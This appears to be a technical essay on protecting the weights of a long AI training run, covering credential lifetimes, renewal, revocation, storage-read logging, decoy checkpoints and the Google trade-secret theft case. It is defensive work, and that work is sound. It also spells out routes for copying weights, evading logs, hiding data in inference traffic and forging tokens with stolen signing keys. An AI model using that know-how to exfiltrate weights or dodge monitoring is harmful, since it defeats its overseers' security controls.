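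### What a thief can copy before a credential expires

A short simple calculation shows how much protection an expiry time gives. Let L be the life of a credential and T the time needed to copy the weights. If the theft happens at a random moment, the time left is equally likely to be anything from zero to L, so the average is L/2. The chance that one stolen credential is enough for a full copy is:

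P = 1 − T/L, or zero if T is longer than L

A stolen one-hour credential has 30 minutes left on average. At 10 gigabits per second, the thief has a 56 per cent chance of copying all 2 TB of run 42's weights before it expires. The table gives the chance for other credential lifetimes and connection speeds.

| Life of the credential | 10 Gbit/s (27 minutes) | 1 Gbit/s (4.4 hours) | 100 Mbit/s (44 hours) |
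|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 hour | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 hours | 96% | 63% | 0% |
| 7 days | Over 99% | 97% | 74% |

A partial copy is possible in every case. With a one-hour credential at 1 gigabit per second, the thief gets 225 GB on average, or about 11 per cent of the weights. If the thief can first reduce the model to its half-terabyte version, copying it takes less than seven minutes at the highest speed, and the chance of success with a one-hour credential rises to 89 per cent.

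A thief with a long-lived key can copy data slowly. If run 42's storage key stayed usable for as long as Microsoft's token did, someone could copy all 2 TB at 22 kilobytes per second, which would be hard to tell from ordinary traffic.

The formula is too favorable to the defender in some ways. An intruder who controls a machine can use even a token bound to that machine. The intruder can also wait for a fresh credential instead of stealing one at a random moment, use it for the full hour, and then take the next one. At 1 gigabit per second, five credentials in a row are enough to copy all 2 TB. Short lifetimes therefore help most when a credential has leaked once, into a log, a chat or a commit, and least when the thief is still inside the system.

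A thief can also steal the checkpoint in two steps. They first copy it to another machine in the same cluster, where the network is fast because training requires it, and then send that copy out slowly. The second step needs no storage credential, so credential expiry limits only the first. To slow the second, the company has to limit all traffic leaving the cluster, not only downloads from the storage system. Anthropic says it does this for the environments that hold its weights.

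Narrowly scoping a credential limits what a thief can copy and can also stop the thief from getting more credentials. If a one-hour credential can read a store of secrets or start new jobs, the thief may gain lasting access long before it expires, as happened at Hugging Face.

### Stolen signing keys

These sums also assume that the thief cannot make new credentials. Someone who steals a signing key can do exactly that.

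On 13 July, agents stole the key that OpenAI's package server used to sign access tokens, and forged an administrator's token with it. The server accepted the token because the signature was correct. Six days later, agents running a different model found the key among files that the first agents had left on the server, and forged another administrator's token, which the server also accepted. OpenAI had evidently not replaced the key, since its investigation of the theft began only after the alert on 19 July.

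For run 42, the most dangerous key to lose would be the one the cluster uses to sign identity tokens. A thief could use it to sign a token for any service account, including run 42's trainer, with any expiry time. The forged token would pass the token service's usual checks, and the service would issue a storage credential for the run, then another an hour later. If the service also checked each token with Kubernetes, it would catch a forgery that named a nonexistent pod, but a thief could name a real one.

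A company can keep the signing key in a hardware device that signs tokens without releasing the key. An intruder who controls the server could still get signatures from the device, but only until the company removed them from the server. Without such a device, the intruder could copy the key, and the company would have to replace it and make every service reject the old one. In a planned replacement, services can accept both keys for a while so that jobs have time to fetch new tokens. After a theft, accepting the old key for any longer would let forged tokens keep working, so all 10,000 pods of run 42 would need new tokens at once.

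## Refreshing credentials in training jobs that run for weeks

Run 42 also has to replace its credentials during normal operation, because short-lived credentials expire within hours and the run lasts 60 days. If a replacement fails, a machine may be unable to save its part of the checkpoint, and the other 9,999 machines may have to wait for it.

### How long a credential can last

According to AWS's *Methods to assume a role*, a role session lasts one hour by default and can be as short as 15 minutes. An administrator can set the maximum for each role from one to 12 hours. If a program uses one role's credentials to obtain another role, which AWS calls role chaining, the new credentials last at most one hour, whatever maximum the administrator has set. Run 42's token service requests the training role on the run's behalf. If the service itself runs under a role, it is chaining roles, so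 the credentials it obtains for the run last at most one hour.

AWS automatically renews credentials for programs on its own computing services, but a program that needs a session policy has to request the role again. Run 42 needs a session policy to keep it out of other runs' folders, so the company has to build its own renewal.

Google Cloud limits the lifetime of access tokens to one hour, or 12 hours for service accounts that an organisation has listed in a policy. Google Cloud's *Create short-lived credentials for multiple service accounts* warns that such credentials do not refresh automatically.

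Access tokens from Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, last 60 to 90 minutes by default, and their lifetime can be set to anything from ten minutes to a day, according to Microsoft's *Configurable token lifetimes*. Azure caches tokens for managed identities, its version of workload identities, for around 24 hours, and nobody can force an early refresh, according to Microsoft's *Managed identity best practice recommendations*.

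Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS* recommends signing shared links to stored files with a key that lasts at most seven days. A link stops working when its key expires, even if the link has a later expiry date. This limit would have prevented the 30-year extension of the token that exposed 38 TB of Microsoft's data.

In Kubernetes, the kubelet requests a new identity token once the old one has passed 80 per cent of its lifetime or is more than 24 hours old, according to Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods*. It therefore requests a replacement for a one-hour token after 48 minutes. Administrators can create a token that never expires, although Kubernetes recommends against it.

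| Credential | Life | Renewal |
|---|---|---|
| AWS role session | 15 minutes to 12 hours; at most 1 hour if chained | Automatic on AWS computing services, unless the job needs a session policy |
| Google Cloud access token | At most 1 hour; 12 hours for listed accounts | The program that created it requests another |
| Microsoft Entra access token | 60 to 90 minutes by default | The client program requests another |
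| Azure managed identity token | Cached for about 24 hours | Azure replaces it, and nobody can speed this up |
| Azure user delegation key | At most 7 days | The program requests another |
| Kubernetes identity token | 1 hour by default | The kubelet replaces it at 80 per cent of its life |

None of these comes close to 60 days, except for the Kubernetes token that never expires.

### Eighteen million renewals

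With one-hour credentials renewed every 48 minutes, each machine in run 42 makes 1,800 renewals in 60 days. Ten thousand machines make 18 million. (Restarts lower the number a little, because new pods start with new credentials.) If each renewal fails independently with probability p, and a single failure stops the run, the chance of at least one stop in N renewals is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in 100 million, P is about 16 per cent. To reduce P to 1 per cent, the company would need no more than one failure in about 1.8 billion renewals.

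A single network request is nowhere near that reliable, but the job has time to retry because it first tries to renew its credential after 48 minutes, and the old one works for another 12. The table is based on an assumed failure rate of one in 1,000 attempts.

| Attempts before expiry | Chance that all of them fail | Chance that the run stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Practically certain |
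| 2 | 1 in 1 million | Practically certain |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 1.8% |
| 4 | 1 in 1 trillion | 0.002% |

At one attempt a minute, a machine gets 12 tries, and scattered faults would practically never stop the run.

### Outages that affect every machine

The table is far too optimistic if the failures have a common cause. A failure rate of one in 1,000 could come from small network faults spread over a month, or from one 43-minute outage of the token service, during which every retry fails. If renewals are evenly spread, about 208 machines come due each minute, and those due as the outage starts lose their credentials 12 minutes later. Any outage longer than that stops run 42.

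Failures in large-scale training may also come in bursts and depend on the system, according to *PHOENIX* (2026), which describes a faster way to recover from them. For example, a damaged network switch could cut off many machines and their route to the token service at the same time.

The time available to survive an outage is the part of the credential's life that remains at renewal. At 80 per cent, the figures for run 42 are:

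| Life of the credential | Renewal after | Outage it can survive | Renewals per machine in 60 days | Requests per second from all machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 12 minutes | 3 minutes | 7,200 | 14 |
| 1 hour | 48 minutes | 12 minutes | 1,800 | 3.5 |
| 12 hours | 9.6 hours | 2.4 hours | 150 | 0.3 |

A 12-hour credential would outlast most outages, but it would also give a thief much longer to copy the weights. Renewing earlier is a safer way to gain time. If each machine renews a one-hour credential after 30 minutes, the run survives a 30-minute outage and a stolen credential still expires within the hour. This requires 2,880 renewals per machine instead of 1,800.

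An expired credential does not have to stop the run, because the machines use the storage credential only to read and save files. A job can report a failed save, carry on training and try again five minutes later. The company then risks losing only the unsaved work. At Meta's rate of interruptions, the chance of a crash in any half-hour is about one in six. A crash while the token service is down would be worse than usual, because the new pods could not get credentials until the service came back.

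### Renewals that arrive together

The rate of 3.5 requests per second holds only if renewals are spread evenly, and a restart bunches them together. All 10,000 pods get their first credentials within a few moments of one another, so they all request new ones 48 minutes later. Google Cloud's default quota is 6,000 token exchanges per project per minute. Run 42 would exceed it at every synchronised renewal, and any other jobs in the same project would also have requests refused. Spread evenly, the same renewals would use less than 4 per cent of the quota. A company can ask for a higher quota, but a larger burst can still overload its own token service.

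Retries can make a burst worse. If requests from thousands of machines fail and they all retry immediately, the service gets the same load again a second later. The usual remedy is for each machine to wait a random time before retrying, and to wait longer after each failure.

Microsoft gives each Entra access token a random lifetime of between 60 and 90 minutes to prevent hourly spikes in load. If run 42's token service did the same and the pods renewed after 80 per cent of the token's lifetime, the first renewals after a restart would be spread over 24 minutes, at about 417 a minute. The restart itself would still cause a burst of requests, since all the pods need a credential before they can load the checkpoint.

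Creating a new identity for each machine at every restart would add another bottleneck. Microsoft warns that Azure limits how quickly a customer can create identities, and that deleted ones still count towards a total for 30 days. It recommends one shared identity, created in advance, for machines that come and go quickly, but separate identities when the log needs to show which machine acted. A company that runs training on Azure has to choose between the two or find another way to record the machine.

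### Old credentials inside a running job

A job can use an expired credential even when the token service is working. The kubelet writes each new identity token to a file, but the program has to reread the file to get it. The Kubernetes documentation suggests doing this on a schedule, such as every five minutes. A program that copied the token into a variable at startup will keep presenting the old one. A token stored in an environment variable also goes out of date, because a running process keeps the values it started with.

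The bug report *BoundServiceAccountTokenVolume* describes this fault in a plugin for Jenkins, a program that builds and tests software automatically. A user looked at the plugin's code and concluded that it reads the token only once. The user had also received emails from AWS listing the accounts still using tokens more than an hour old. A second report says that Jenkins pods on Amazon's Kubernetes service did not refresh their tokens, so somebody had to kill them every 90 days.

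The pods lasted 90 days because Kubernetes, to avoid breaking older software, can extend the life of the default token, which a pod uses to authenticate to the cluster itself. The sample token in Kubernetes' documentation has a warning time about an hour after issue but expires 365 days after issue. The extension does not cover tokens for other services, such as the one that run 42 presents to the token service. But a company that tests a 60-day job with a 90-day token will not see the fault, and a thief with a copy of that token could use it for up to 90 days.

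Large jobs have more places where an old credential can persist. The training framework PyTorch can load data in separate worker processes, each of which starts with a copy of its parent's settings. If the parent later renews its credential in memory, the workers don't receive the new one. The data loader may then fail an hour into the run while the main program, on the same machine, can still save checkpoints. Such a failure can be hard to trace. Wan and colleagues found that more than 10 per cent of incidents at ByteDance were implicit failures, such as jobs that hang or slow down without a clear error message.

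In some jobs, an expired credential goes undetected until the job tries to save. Run 42 writes a checkpoint every five minutes, so the failure would soon show up. A smaller job that writes its results once, after ten hours of work, could lose all of them. Saving in the background, which the PyTorch and JAX frameworks both support, can delay detection further, because a failed save may go undetected until the program checks whether it succeeded.

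A job can also fail because it requests a credential that lasts too long. GitLab's software for running build and test jobs used to request a storage credential that would last as long as the job's time limit. GitLab's *Limit UploadARN session duration to 1 hour* reports that AWS refused any request for more than an hour because the software was chaining roles. A job with a two-hour limit therefore couldn't upload its files, even if it had finished in ten minutes. GitLab fixed this by requesting at most one hour.

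Frequent restarts can hide a refresh bug. Suppose run 42 never renews its credentials but gets new 12-hour ones at each restart. If interruptions came at random times and at Meta's average rate, only about 1.3 per cent of the stretches between restarts would last longer than 12 hours. The run would hit the bug about seven times in 60 days, but a short test would probably not trigger it. With one-hour credentials, about 70 per cent of the stretches would be long enough to expose the bug, so an engineer would find it on the first day.

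### Jobs that outlive their owner's permission

A job that runs on a person's credentials depends on that person's session. In an example from AWS, someone ten hours into a 12-hour session switches to a role that would normally last five hours, but the role lasts only the remaining two.

Companies may also require people to sign in again at intervals. Google Workspace's *Set session length for Google Cloud services* warns that some programs crash when this happens, and that others run on a server under a person's credentials with nobody there to sign in. Google advises exempting programs that can't handle the requirement. An exempt training job that uses an engineer's credentials would keep that engineer's access indefinitely, and closing the engineer's account on their last day of work could stop the run.

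A workload identity removes this dependence but can let a run keep its access for too long. If the engineer who started run 42 changes teams on day 20, the run keeps its access for another 40 days. The company wants this for its main training run, but it is less desirable for a forgotten private experiment, which could renew its credential every 48 minutes for a year.

The token service could check at each renewal that the run still has a named owner and an end date. The company would need to warn people well before a run's end date, or it would stop its own training runs. It also has to remove leftover permissions and identities afterwards, because Azure does not delete an identity's permissions when the identity is deleted, and a shared identity remains until an administrator removes it.

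### What older systems did about long jobs

Computing centres had to refresh credentials during long jobs decades before anyone trained a large language model. Four systems show how they did it. The credential lifetimes are common defaults, which administrators can change.

| System | What the job carries | Usual limit | What longer jobs use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerberos | A ticket | Hours, renewable for about a week | A file with the account's long-lived key |
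| Hadoop | A delegation token | 7 days | The same kind of key file, sent with the job |
| Grid computing | A proxy certificate and its private key | 12 hours | A longer-lived credential in a MyProxy server |
| SciTokens with HTCondor | An access token | Minutes to hours | A refresh token on the machine that submitted the job |

Kerberos is a login system from the 1980s that many organisations still use. A user types a password and receives a ticket, which other services accept until it expires. Unattended jobs have nobody to type the password, so administrators store the account's long-lived key in a file called a keytab.

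Hadoop, a system for storing and processing large datasets, gives each job a delegation token so that thousands of machines do not all have to contact the Kerberos server. A scheduler renews the token once a day, but by default not beyond seven days. Run 42 would need at least nine tokens in a row. Spark, a program that often runs on Hadoop, accepts a keytab for longer jobs and copies it to the machine that coordinates the job. That machine logs in periodically and distributes new tokens. This works, but the keytab is a long-lived secret, and the seven-day limit was meant to keep such secrets out of the job.

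Grid computing connected the machines of many universities and laboratories. A scientist used a personal certificate to sign a temporary one, called a proxy certificate, which travelled with the job. Because a job could wait 12 hours in a queue, many scientists left a longer-lived credential, typically good for a week, on a MyProxy server, from which the scheduler could fetch new proxies. This kept the longer-lived credentials in one protected place, but it also made the server a valuable target.

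SciTokens, a project for scientific computing, uses OAuth tokens that list the permitted actions, such as reading one folder. HTCondor, a job scheduler, can keep the refresh token on the submitting machine and send only short-lived access tokens to the machines that run the job.

All of these systems have a longer-lived secret. They differ in how many machines hold it and how well the company can protect those machines. Run 42's design resembles MyProxy and SciTokens because none of the 10,000 training machines needs a copy of its longer-lived secrets, which are the cluster's signing key and whatever the token service uses to prove its identity to the storage system.

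### How often a run restarts

A long training job needs new credentials every time it restarts, as well as renewals while it runs. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that 419 of the 466 interruptions in Meta's 54-day run were unexpected, or about one every three hours.

A newer run had a similar problem at a smaller scale. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts 103 recoveries during a training run of 21.9 days on 6,144 processors. Excluding the 1.7 days the cluster spent on other work, the job recovered about five times a day. Per processor, that is roughly 60 per cent more often than at Meta, although the two reports may not count the same events. At Beam's daily rate, run 42 would restart about 300 times, compared with 520 at Meta's.

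Beam's median recovery took 9.7 minutes from the failure to the first new training step. Detecting the failure, clearing away the old job and assigning machines took 5.5 minutes, and starting the training program took 4.2. An approval that added ten minutes would roughly double the recovery time.

The delay could be much longer at night. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) examined a cluster of 504 processors, where some failures went unaddressed for up to 53 hours because they happened at night or at a weekend. The median downtime was 3.3 hours in 17 cases that people fixed by hand and 1.9 hours in four cases where automatic retry succeeded. Four cases are very few, and some of the difference is probably because automatic retry works mainly on temporary faults, which are easier to fix. A large AI company can pay people to be on duty all night, but someone who approves eight restarts a day,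 nearly all of them genuine, has little reason to check each one closely.

These delays are another reason to review a run once and let it restart without new approval. Human approval is better suited to planned restarts for code changes, because an engineer is already present.

### Renewal agents, storage proxies and separate roles

A company can reduce refresh failures by moving credential renewal out of the training code, for example into a renewal agent on each machine. The agent is a small program that gets credentials from the token service, retries at random intervals and gives the current credential to any process that requests it. Engineers then have to write the renewal logic only once. The agent doesn't help a process that requests a credential once and keeps it, so the storage library has to request the current one before each operation or when the old one is about to expire.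 An intruder on the machine can also request credentials from the agent.

With a storage proxy, the training job sends its identity token to a service inside the cluster, which reads or writes the file for it. The job never receives a storage credential, so only the proxy has to renew them. The proxy can refuse a job's next request as soon as an administrator removes that job's permission, and it can also count how much each job reads.

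The main drawback of the proxy is the bandwidth it needs. If run 42 sends every checkpoint through it, 14 TB every five minutes comes to about 370 gigabits per second. The company would need many proxy servers, which together could read every run's weights, and a fault in them would stop all training. The company could instead put a proxy on each machine, but it would then have to protect storage credentials on 10,000 machines.

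Another weakness of the design so far is that Run 42's credential allows both reading and writing at all times. The job writes checkpoints throughout the run but reads one only when it starts or restarts. The company could separate the two roles, giving the job a writing credential that it renews throughout the run and a reading credential only when it starts or restarts.

If the reading credential lasts 15 minutes, the AWS minimum, then 520 restarts would leave a valid one available for 130 of the 1,440 hours. A thief who arrives at a random moment would find a valid credential about 9 per cent of the time, or up to 36 per cent if each one lasted an hour. Fifteen minutes should usually be enough, since Beam's training program took a median of 4.2 minutes to start, but a slow restart might need a second credential.

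The token service has to enforce this limit. If a job can request a reading credential at any time, so can an intruder in the job. The service should issue one only after the scheduler reports a restart, though an intruder could still get one by crashing the job. Separate roles also don't protect the weights already in the machines' memory. They protect mainly against credentials that leak from a running job into logs or crash dumps, and they keep an intruder on one machine from using its credential to download the other 9,999 shards.

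Microsoft lists more specific permissions for Azure, with separate ones for reading a file, creating a new one and writing to an existing one. A job with only the create permission could save new checkpoints but not overwrite old ones, which would close a gap in the policy for run 42. Engineers would have to test this with their checkpoint software, because some programs write a temporary file and rename it, or read a file back to check it.

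### Revoking access while a job runs

A stolen credential stops working when it expires, even if nobody has noticed the theft. Once someone notices, an hour may be too long to wait for expiry, and cloud systems differ in how quickly they can revoke a credential.

| Credential | How to revoke it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Google user access token | Withdraw the application's access, delete the token or suspend the user | Usually a few seconds |
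| Azure storage link signed with a delegation key | Revoke the key or remove the signer's permissions | Some delay, because Azure caches both |
| Azure managed identity with permissions from a group | Remove it from the group | Up to several hours |
| AWS role session | Add an explicit denial for sessions that began before a chosen time | Usually short |

The fastest of these is little use to a training job. *All access tokens aren't created equal* (2023) explains that a Google user access token always belongs to a person, not a service account.

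Changes to group membership in Azure take effect slowly because a job's token lists the groups its identity belongs to. Removing the identity from a group doesn't change the token in Azure's cache, so the job keeps its access until Azure replaces that token. Microsoft recommends attaching permissions directly to the identity when changes need to take effect quickly.

Credentials that cannot be revoked quickly, or at all, need short lifetimes to limit how long a thief can use them. According to its *Token Lifetime Policy*, the UK Ministry of Justice refuses requests from its own teams for tokens that last longer than an hour. If it allowed eight-hour tokens, it could not end a thief's session until the eight hours had passed.

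Broad revocation can stop jobs that were not its target. All training jobs in the example share one AWS role, so a denial for every session that began before noon would cut off all the company's runs, not just run 42. They would then all request new credentials from the token service at the same time. Revoking an Azure delegation key has a similar effect, since every link signed with that key stops working. A company can limit the damage by restricting the denial to the affected run, or by using a separate key for each run.

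Revocation also fails if an intruder can use a pod's identity token to get a new storage credential. To remove an intruder from run 42, the company would need to act in this order:

1. Tell the token service to refuse all requests from run 42.
2. Add an explicit denial at the storage system for the credentials it has already issued to the run.
3. Delete the run's pods.
4. Start new pods from clean software, with a checkpoint that the intruder could not have changed.

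Run 42 already stops about every three hours for ordinary faults, so stopping its 10,000 machines for one suspicious alert is a small disruption, though an administrator might hesitate to do it. If the alert turns out to be false, the company loses the few minutes of work since the last checkpoint and perhaps ten minutes of restarting.

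## What logs of checkpoint reads can and cannot show

A company can revoke a stolen credential only once somebody notices the theft. The most direct evidence is a log of reads from the storage system, but on AWS the company has to turn that log on. By default, AWS's logging service, CloudTrail, records only management events, which create, change or delete resources. AWS's *WKLD.07* explains that these don't include reads of individual files, and advises customers to log such reads for any storage that holds sensitive data. AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events* states that CloudTrail's built-in Event history leaves them out too, so a company that didn't turn on the log can't look up the reads afterwards.

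### One entry in the log

Suppose run 42 has just restarted, and pod trainer-0173 reads the first 8 MB of its 1.4 GB shard. A full record of that read would look like this:

| Field | Value | What an investigator learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 09:02:14 | When the request arrived |
| Role | training-job | The kind of reader, which is the same for every run |
| Session | run-42-trainer-0173 | The run and the pod, if the token service chose the name |
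| Credential ID | The ID of the credential issued at 09:00 | Which temporary credential the requester used |
| Operation | Read | That the requester did not write or delete |
| File | run-42/step-120000/shard-0173 | Which part of which checkpoint |
| Bytes sent | 8,000,000 | How much data left the storage system |
| Source address | 10.4.17.3 | Which machine apparently received it |
| Error | None | That the policy allowed the read |
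| Job or approval | No such field | Nothing, without a second list |

AWS splits this information between two logs. The CloudTrail entry, described in AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 2*, identifies the requester in detail, including the session, the chain of roles behind it and whether a person logged in with a second factor, but it gives the number of bytes only for some operations. The server access log gives the bytes sent, the size of the file and the duration of the request. But the sample record in AWS's *Log format in CloudWatch Logs* identifies the requester only as "DataAnalystRole", a role that many people might share. All training jobs in the example use one role, so records like this could not distinguish run 42 from the other runs. Both logs include a request ID, which an investigator can use to match the two records of one read.

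The token service has to supply the information that links a read to a job or an approval. It can put the run and the pod in the session name, and keep a list of the credentials it issues, with the pod or approval for each. CloudTrail entries can include the credential's ID, as AWS's sample entry for a read does, so an investigator can look up the ID in that list.

AWS typically delivers CloudTrail entries within five minutes. In that time a thief with a 10-gigabit connection could copy 375 GB, almost a fifth of run 42's weights, so an automatic alert could still interrupt a theft of the full 2 TB. It would probably come too late for the half-terabyte version, which takes less than seven minutes to copy. AWS does not guarantee delivery, so a missing entry does not prove that nobody read the file.

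### Fourteen million reads a day

If run 42's pods read 8 MB at a time, a restart that reads 14 TB creates 1.75 million log entries, and eight restarts a day create 14 million. A thief who copies the 2 TB of weights adds 250,000 entries, less than 2 per cent of a normal day's total. If the thief spreads the copying over the run's 60 days, it adds about 4,200 entries a day, or 0.03 per cent.

Suppose a detector examines every entry and wrongly flags one in 100,000. It would raise 140 false alarms a day, or about 51,000 a year. If one theft that year set off one alarm, the security team would have to find it among the false ones. To raise only one false alarm a week, the detector could wrongly flag only one in 98 million entries.

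The detector would raise fewer false alarms if it grouped the log entries and judged each load of a checkpoint as a whole. At 200 loads a day, roughly the rate that Wan and colleagues counted at ByteDance, even a much worse detector that wrongly flags one load in 1,000 would raise a false alarm only once every five days on average. But counting requests would still not identify the thief, because an evaluation job reads the same 2 TB once from the same files and can look identical to a theft.

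The log costs too little to justify leaving it off. AWS charges $0.10 for every 100,000 entries, which comes to $14 a day for the reads from run 42's restarts. Logging the writes would cost about $504 a day, because the run saves 14 TB 288 times a day in 8 MB pieces, which makes about 504 million entries. Over 60 days, the reads and writes together would cost about $31,000, very little for a run of this size. AWS's *Logging data events* describes filters that would let the company log only reads, but it would then have no record of an intruder overwriting a checkpoint.

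### Matching each read to a job or an approval

A more useful test is whether the company can explain each read. Its scheduler has a list of the jobs that are running and their machines, and its approval system has a list of the researchers who may currently read a checkpoint. A program can compare every log entry with these lists. It accepts a read if it finds a job or approval that meets all of these conditions:

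1. The token service issued the credential for that job or approval.
2. The file is one that the job or researcher should read.
3. The source address belongs to a machine that the job or researcher uses.
4. The read took place while the job was loading its checkpoint, or before the approval ended.
5. The total number of bytes is about what the task needs.

The table applies these conditions to five reads.

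| Read | Comparison with the lists | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pod trainer-0173 reads 1.4 GB two minutes after a restart | All conditions met | Accepted |
| The same pod reads 2 TB | Over 1,400 times its share | Alarm |
| An evaluation job's credential reads weights from another job's machine | Wrong source address | Alarm |
| A researcher's credential still works 20 minutes after the approval ends | Too late | Alarm |
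| An evaluation job with altered code reads the weights and passes them on | All conditions met | Accepted, wrongly |

This method also produces false alarms, for example when a spare machine joins run 42 before the scheduler has added it to the list. Engineers can find and fix the causes, so the number of false alarms should fall over time. A company that requires approval for every direct read by a person also has fewer reads to explain. Anthropic says one benefit of its two-party control is that it reduces the area the company has to monitor.

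The last row shows the main weakness. Anyone who can start or change a job can make a theft look like a legitimate read, so the company also has to check where the data goes after the read. The source address in the log shows only the first place the data went, and not always reliably. If all the pods reach the storage system through one gateway, every entry may show the gateway's address.

Records of outgoing network traffic cover the next step. Anthropic reports that introducing limits on outgoing data forced it to learn how data left its systems, and that this improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. It expects the limits to become low enough over time that an attacker would find it very difficult to copy the weights before detection. How low they have to be depends on how long detection takes:

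Data lost = outgoing rate × time until someone stops it

If the company takes a week to notice the theft, a thief can copy all 2 TB at 3.3 megabytes per second, or the half-terabyte version at 0.8 megabytes per second. A rate limit that prevents a full copy for a week is therefore about 400 times stricter than one that prevents it for 27 minutes.

Refused requests are also useful evidence, and there should be far fewer of them. CloudTrail records an error when the storage policy denies a read, so a researcher who tries to open a checkpoint without approval leaves an entry. There is at least one exception. AWS customers can also block requests at a VPC endpoint, the private connection between their network and the storage service. The edition of AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events* for its China regions states that CloudTrail does not deliver entries for requests that the endpoint's policy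 denies, so a company that blocks an intruder there may not learn that anyone tried.

### Decoy checkpoints

A fake checkpoint can set off an alarm when anyone reads it. Many of RAND's experts thought such decoys were ineffective, but Anthropic lists honeypots, a broader term for decoys, among its monitoring measures.

Much depends on how the thief chooses a file. If a company keeps m real checkpoints and adds d decoys that look the same, a thief who copies one at random picks a decoy with this probability:

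P = d / (m + d)

With 360 real checkpoints and 40 decoys, someone who opens one at random has a 10 per cent chance of opening a decoy. A thief who copies the whole folder will certainly read a decoy, but an engineer who looks up the latest checkpoint's name in the training run's configuration almost certainly won't. Decoys therefore work better against an outsider or AI agent searching unfamiliar storage than against a researcher who knows which file to take.

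A convincing decoy must be as large as a real checkpoint, because anyone who can list the folder can see the file sizes. Forty decoys of 14 TB would take up 560 TB, compared with about 5,000 TB for the real checkpoints. The decoys can contain random numbers, since encrypted weights look random. Engineers would also have to prevent the restart program from loading a decoy. If the program loads the newest checkpoint in the folder, a decoy with a recent date could stop the run.

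Backup tools and searches for stray copies would also read the decoys. The company can ignore reads by those tools, but then a thief who steals a backup tool's credential avoids the alarm. The people who maintain the list of exceptions also know which checkpoints are fake.

### Reads that leave no entry

The storage log records reads only in places where the company has turned it on, so the company first needs to know where its checkpoints are. OpenAI found one checkpoint of a restricted model family only after it had locked down the rest.

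Even a complete storage log shows only which credential read a checkpoint, not who used it. Giving each pod its own session name distinguishes the jobs in the log, but an administrator who opens a command line inside pod trainer-0173 can read files under that pod's name. The company can log every such command-line session and compare its times with the times of the reads. This won't catch someone who has added copying instructions to the job's code, because the job then makes the reads without anyone opening a command line.

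Copies on local disks, such as those ByteDance's newer system uses for restarts, are harder to track because the central storage log does not cover them. Each machine's operating system can record which program opened which file, and CloudTrail can accept entries from outside AWS, so investigators could search all the records in one place. But an administrator of the machine may be able to stop the recording, and an entry for an opened file may not include how much the program read.

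Shared file systems have the same problem if they record only that a job attached a folder. AWS can log API requests to its managed file systems, but these logs don't show when a program opens a checkpoint as an ordinary file, because that makes no API request. Logs can also miss checkpoints read from a disk snapshot, which is a saved image of a disk. A snapshot of a training machine's disk includes any checkpoint stored there. AWS can log direct reads of snapshots, but this is also off by default.

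If the copies are encrypted and the key service logs each request for a data key, that log is a second record for all of them. A thief who finds a forgotten copy has to request the key to read it, and the request is logged. A job that already has the key can read the copy without a new request, so the log won't show that read.

Someone who copies the weights from an inference server's memory also leaves no entry in the storage log. The company can restrict debugging tools and log their use, but a flaw in the server's own software might let an attacker read the memory without those tools. The remaining evidence is then outgoing traffic, and it is easy to hide data in the traffic of a busy service. A service that sends a million answers a day, at 6 KB each, sends 6 GB. A thief who adds 10 per cent to that traffic needs about nine years to extract 2 TB of weights, but only 33 days if the service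 sends 100 million answers a day.

Administrators may be able to edit the log itself. A common defence is to give each entry a fingerprint that also depends on the previous one:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entry n)

H is a function that turns any text into a short fingerprint, and it is practically impossible to find a different text with the same fingerprint. If an administrator changes entry 500, its fingerprint and all later ones change. An investigator can detect this by comparing the latest fingerprint with a copy that the administrator cannot reach. AWS offers an integrity check for log files and recommends turning it on. Companies can also collect the logs of all their AWS accounts in one place, which the administrators of the training cluster should not control.

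These measures protect existing log entries, but an administrator could turn logging off, copy the weights and turn logging back on. Turning it off should create a management event, which AWS records by default, but someone has to see that event and respond. Requiring a second person to approve any change to the logging settings is safer.

### What Google's logs caught

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, had permission to read the trade secrets he stole. He joined in 2019 and worked on the software that runs Google's AI data centres. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven counts of economic espionage.

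Google monitored its staff closely. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), it logged employees' network activity, including file transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox, and had a separate system for detecting leaks. It also combined badge scans, login addresses and two-factor logins in one database, which both software and human analysts checked. If someone logged in from one place and scanned a badge in another, the security team received an alert. The indictment gives this timeline:

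- 21 May 2022: Ding begins to upload confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account.
- 2 May 2023: He makes the last upload of this series, which comes to more than 1,000 files.
- 2 December 2023: While in China, he uploads more files to a second personal account.
- 8 December 2023: Google has detected the December upload, and an investigator questions him. He signs a statement that he has deleted all copies.
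- 29 December 2023: Google learns that he has presented his own company at an investor conference in Beijing. It searches his network history and finds the earlier uploads.

Google found the first upload 587 days after Ding made it. He had copied text from the original files into the Notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded the PDFs. This helped him avoid immediate detection, presumably because the new files did not look like the originals. The indictment does not explain why Google caught the December upload and not the others. Ding's presence in China may have helped Google catch it, but he had also spent almost five months there during the earlier series.

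Google had records of the first uploads all along, but found them only when something outside its logs gave it a reason to search. It could have searched three weeks earlier, when it questioned the engineer about the December upload. In those weeks he booked a one-way flight to Beijing. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* adds that he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, and therefore after he had signed the statement.

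The discovery came so late that Google would have found none of the earlier uploads if it had deleted its logs after 180 days. AWS's example schedule keeps CloudTrail logs for seven years but moves them to slower archive storage after 180 days, and an investigator has to restore them before searching them.

Ding also got around the badge records by having a colleague scan his badge at the office entrance on 4, 6 and 8 December, while Ding was in China. The badge system correctly recorded the card, just as a storage log correctly records a stolen credential. Google discovered the deception by watching video of the entrance, which did not depend on the card.

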